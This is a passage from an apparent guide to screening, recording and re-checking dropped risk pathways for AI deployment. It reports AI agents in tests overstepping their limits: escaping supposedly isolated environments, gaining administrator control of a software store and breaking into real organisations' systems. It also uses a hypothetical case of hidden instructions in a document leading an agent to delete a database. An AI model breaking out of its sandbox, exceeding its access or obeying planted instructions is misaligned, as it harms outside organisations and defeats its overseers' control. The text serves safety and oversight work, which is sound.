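- On 4 July, the agents' activity caused the software store to fail. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it.
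- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed the tests after making repairs.
- On 8 July, agents reached the internet again by a different route.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some of the warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. They repaired the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests. But the agents had disproved the assumption that the environment was isolated, and OpenAI's main failure was not re-screening every test that relied on it.

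OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company. The earliest incident was in April, but neither company noticed until July. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

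The mistake here resembles misusing the first nuclear criterion, that a hazard cannot start. "The agent has no internet access" is a good reason to drop a pathway, but someone has to check that it's true. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Isolation also doesn't help if testers open the connection on purpose. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude model that was deliberately given internet access took unauthorised actions online.

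#### Whether testing would have been on the list

A test is a use of an AI system, so it can start a deployment pathway. A team that takes "deployment" to mean public release would easily leave tests out. Anthropic acknowledges that a test with only fictional scenarios may appear low-risk, because nothing in it is supposed to be real.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview and names six pathways, such as sabotaging safety research or hiding weaknesses in code, all focused on use of the model inside Anthropic. It sets aside pathways based on outside use because the model was not generally available. It also notes that test environments might have faulty settings and that Anthropic's offline monitoring didn't cover most evaluations. But none of the six pathways starts with a test and ends with damage to another company.

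This doesn't prove that Anthropic's screening failed. The assessment covered misaligned actions that could make much larger harms more likely, not honest mistakes, and it was of a different model from the three in the incidents. Neither company's account shows that anyone listed testing as a pathway and then dropped it based on a stated criterion. OpenAI says only that its controls balanced security and usefulness, given how it understood the threat at the time. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about how well any particular screening threshold works.

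Whether a numerical screening would have kept the pathway depends on the harm chosen. The screening might well have dropped it under California's definition of catastrophic risk, but should have kept it if the harm was unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. Even a chance of one in 100,000 per run implies about 1.4 break-ins over 141,006 runs. The actual rate was about one run in 23,500.

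An analyst might also miss that a test can be more dangerous than public use, even though fewer people are involved. In early experiments, OpenAI found that using the instructions and software from its products could reduce its models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Good behaviour in other tests could not have justified dropping the pathway either. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

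### Recording why a pathway was dropped

A useful record gives the facts behind each decision and says who checked them. The company with the coding agent could record its decision about hidden instructions like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Pathway | An instruction hidden in an outside document makes the agent delete the customer database |
| Reason for dropping it | Bounding estimate of 0.001 losses per year, against a threshold of 0.004 |
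| Facts relied on | The backup store has a separate login; the agent obeyed none of 300 planted documents |
| Who checked, and when | The database administrator tried the login on 3 September; two testers ran the documents on the current model on 5 September |
| Reopen if | The model, the login or the kind of documents changes |
| Expiry date | 5 May |

For the Anthropic tests, "no internet access" would have gone in the third row, and an empty fourth row would have shown that nobody had checked it. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to verify the settings before every evaluation and to confirm that each task has a solution, since an agent that can't solve its task often looks for another way.

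The company should be able to search its screening records by the facts each decision relied on. If the backup login turns out to be shared after all, an analyst can then find every pathway that was screened on the assumption that it wasn't. Without this search, the team would probably fix the login without revisiting those decisions.

### Independent review

Reviewers should read the list of dropped pathways before they read the detailed studies, because nobody else is likely to look at that list again. They also need the authority to reinstate a dropped pathway.

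The scope of a review matters as much as the reviewers' independence. METR sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for six days and took no payment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. But OpenAI set the dates they would examine, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were out of scope. METR's report explains in detail what the agents did but doesn't establish whether the fixes are adequate. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine the root causes of such incidents and whether the developer's fixes would address them. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

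The people who did the screening shouldn't have the only say in who reviews it, because they could pick someone sympathetic. Since April 2026, for example, the trust that oversees Anthropic has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but the trust must approve them.

### Checking a sample of the dropped pathways

A company can measure how often its screening is wrong by fully assessing a random sample of the pathways it screened out. Otherwise it will learn only about the mistakes that cause accidents. Anthropic found this kind of error in its training, where human reviewers had dismissed automated warnings about some faulty environments as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use. The company is now tightening its rules for dismissing a warning.

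A small sample gives only weak reassurance. Suppose a company has dropped thirty pathways and studies six. If all six were correctly dropped, as many as ten of the thirty could still have been wrongly dropped, at the usual 95% confidence level. To reduce that limit to three, the company would have to study fifteen, which is half the list. Combining results from several deployments or rounds of screening is more practical. If sixty randomly chosen pathways were all correctly dropped, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/60, or 5%, assuming the screening method stayed the same throughout.

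The size of the errors matters too. Suppose each of the thirty discarded pathways was roughly estimated at 0.9% of the total risk, or 27% together, and full studies of five of them give 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 5.8% of that original total. The average is 1.8%, so the discarded risk is probably nearer 54% than 27%. Most of the difference comes from one pathway, so the company should find out why that pathway's estimate was so low and whether other estimates were based on the same assumption.

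The analyst who does the full study shouldn't see the rough estimate first, because people tend to find what they expect. The company can also study more of the pathways that could cause severe harm, as long as it weights each result correctly when calculating the average.

Random checks often miss very rare failures. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 1,000 of its 141,006 runs, it would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six that broke into real systems. When a failure is this rare and a computer can do the first pass, it makes sense to check everything. Sampling the pathways that screening dropped also can't reveal a pathway that nobody listed.

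### What should trigger a new screening

A company should decide in advance which changes reopen which decisions:

| Change | Pathways to reopen |
|---|---|
| A new model, or further training | Those dropped because of tests on the old model, including inability claims |
| A new tool, login or connection | Those dropped because the agent couldn't reach something |
| New users, or much heavier use | Those whose frequency depended on the old pattern of use |
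| Release of the model's weights | Those that rely on filters, monitoring or the ability to switch the model off |
| An incident or near miss | Those that rely on the safeguard that failed |

The company has to repeat the screening before it releases the weights, because it can't recall the copies afterwards.

Incidents at other organizations should also prompt a repeat screening. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, stopped its cyber tests the same day, and had identified all three incidents by the following day. By then, the earliest incident was about three months old.

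Responders can decide whether to act on a warning by checking whether it contradicts a fact in the screening record. This is better than acting on every warning, because monitoring systems produce many false alarms, and a company that stopped work for each one would soon start ignoring them. In June, an agent that the record described as confined was probing the network, so responders had a reason to stop the run even though they didn't know what would follow.

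The rule should also say what happens while people are still unsure. In June, OpenAI's staff let the run continue. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using lessons from this incident. A better test would use an attack that the monitor's designers hadn't seen.

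Repeating the whole screening after every update would take too much work, and people would soon find reasons to skip it. With good records, analysts need to reopen only the pathways whose facts have changed. A full repeat is sometimes necessary. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It put those back into use only after fixing them, though some flawed environments still got through.

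Developers sometimes use their own judgment to decide when to repeat an analysis. Anthropic wrote in April that it was likely to redo its analysis for training runs that could plausibly change its overall assessment. This makes sense for a broad assessment, but someone has to notice that a training run could have this effect. The triggers in the table are easier to apply because they refer to events that staff can't easily overlook.

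### Expiry dates

Triggers miss gradual change. OpenAI points out that a security gap can come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, none of which would look important enough to reopen a decision. Each decision to drop a pathway should therefore also expire on a set date unless someone renews it.

If the contribution c doubles every d months, it reaches the threshold t after

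d × log₂(t / c) months.

If a pathway's risk is a tenth of the threshold and doubles every four months, it will reach the threshold in 4 × log₂ 10, or about 13, months. The four-month doubling time is an assumption, because nobody has measured how fast the risk from a typical AI pathway grows. Some pathways will become less dangerous as safeguards improve. The company should use a cautious growth rate and change it when its own incident records support a better estimate.

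| Contribution when dropped | Doubles every 4 months | Every 8 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the threshold | 6 months | 13 months | 19 months |
| A tenth | 13 months | 27 months | 40 months |
| A hundredth | 27 months | 53 months | 80 months |

The hidden-instructions pathway was at a quarter of its threshold, so under the four-month assumption its decision expires after eight months, on the 5 May date in the record. If a new study would take two months, it has to start in early March.

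A company that prefers a fixed schedule can instead calculate the cutoff from the time between screenings. A contribution that doubles every four months grows 2.8 times in six months. If the company screens every six months, it should drop only pathways below about 35% of the threshold, so that they stay below it until the next screening.

The estimate of the combined risk from dropped pathways needs its own expiry date, which can come much sooner. If those pathways together make up 4.5% of the total and the allowance is 5%, they will exceed it after about 18 days at the same rate of growth. To stay within the allowance for six months, they would have to start at no more than about 1.8%.

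For this calculation, the company has to use the total from the day of the first screening. Otherwise, if every pathway grew at the same rate, their shares would never change and no decision would expire.
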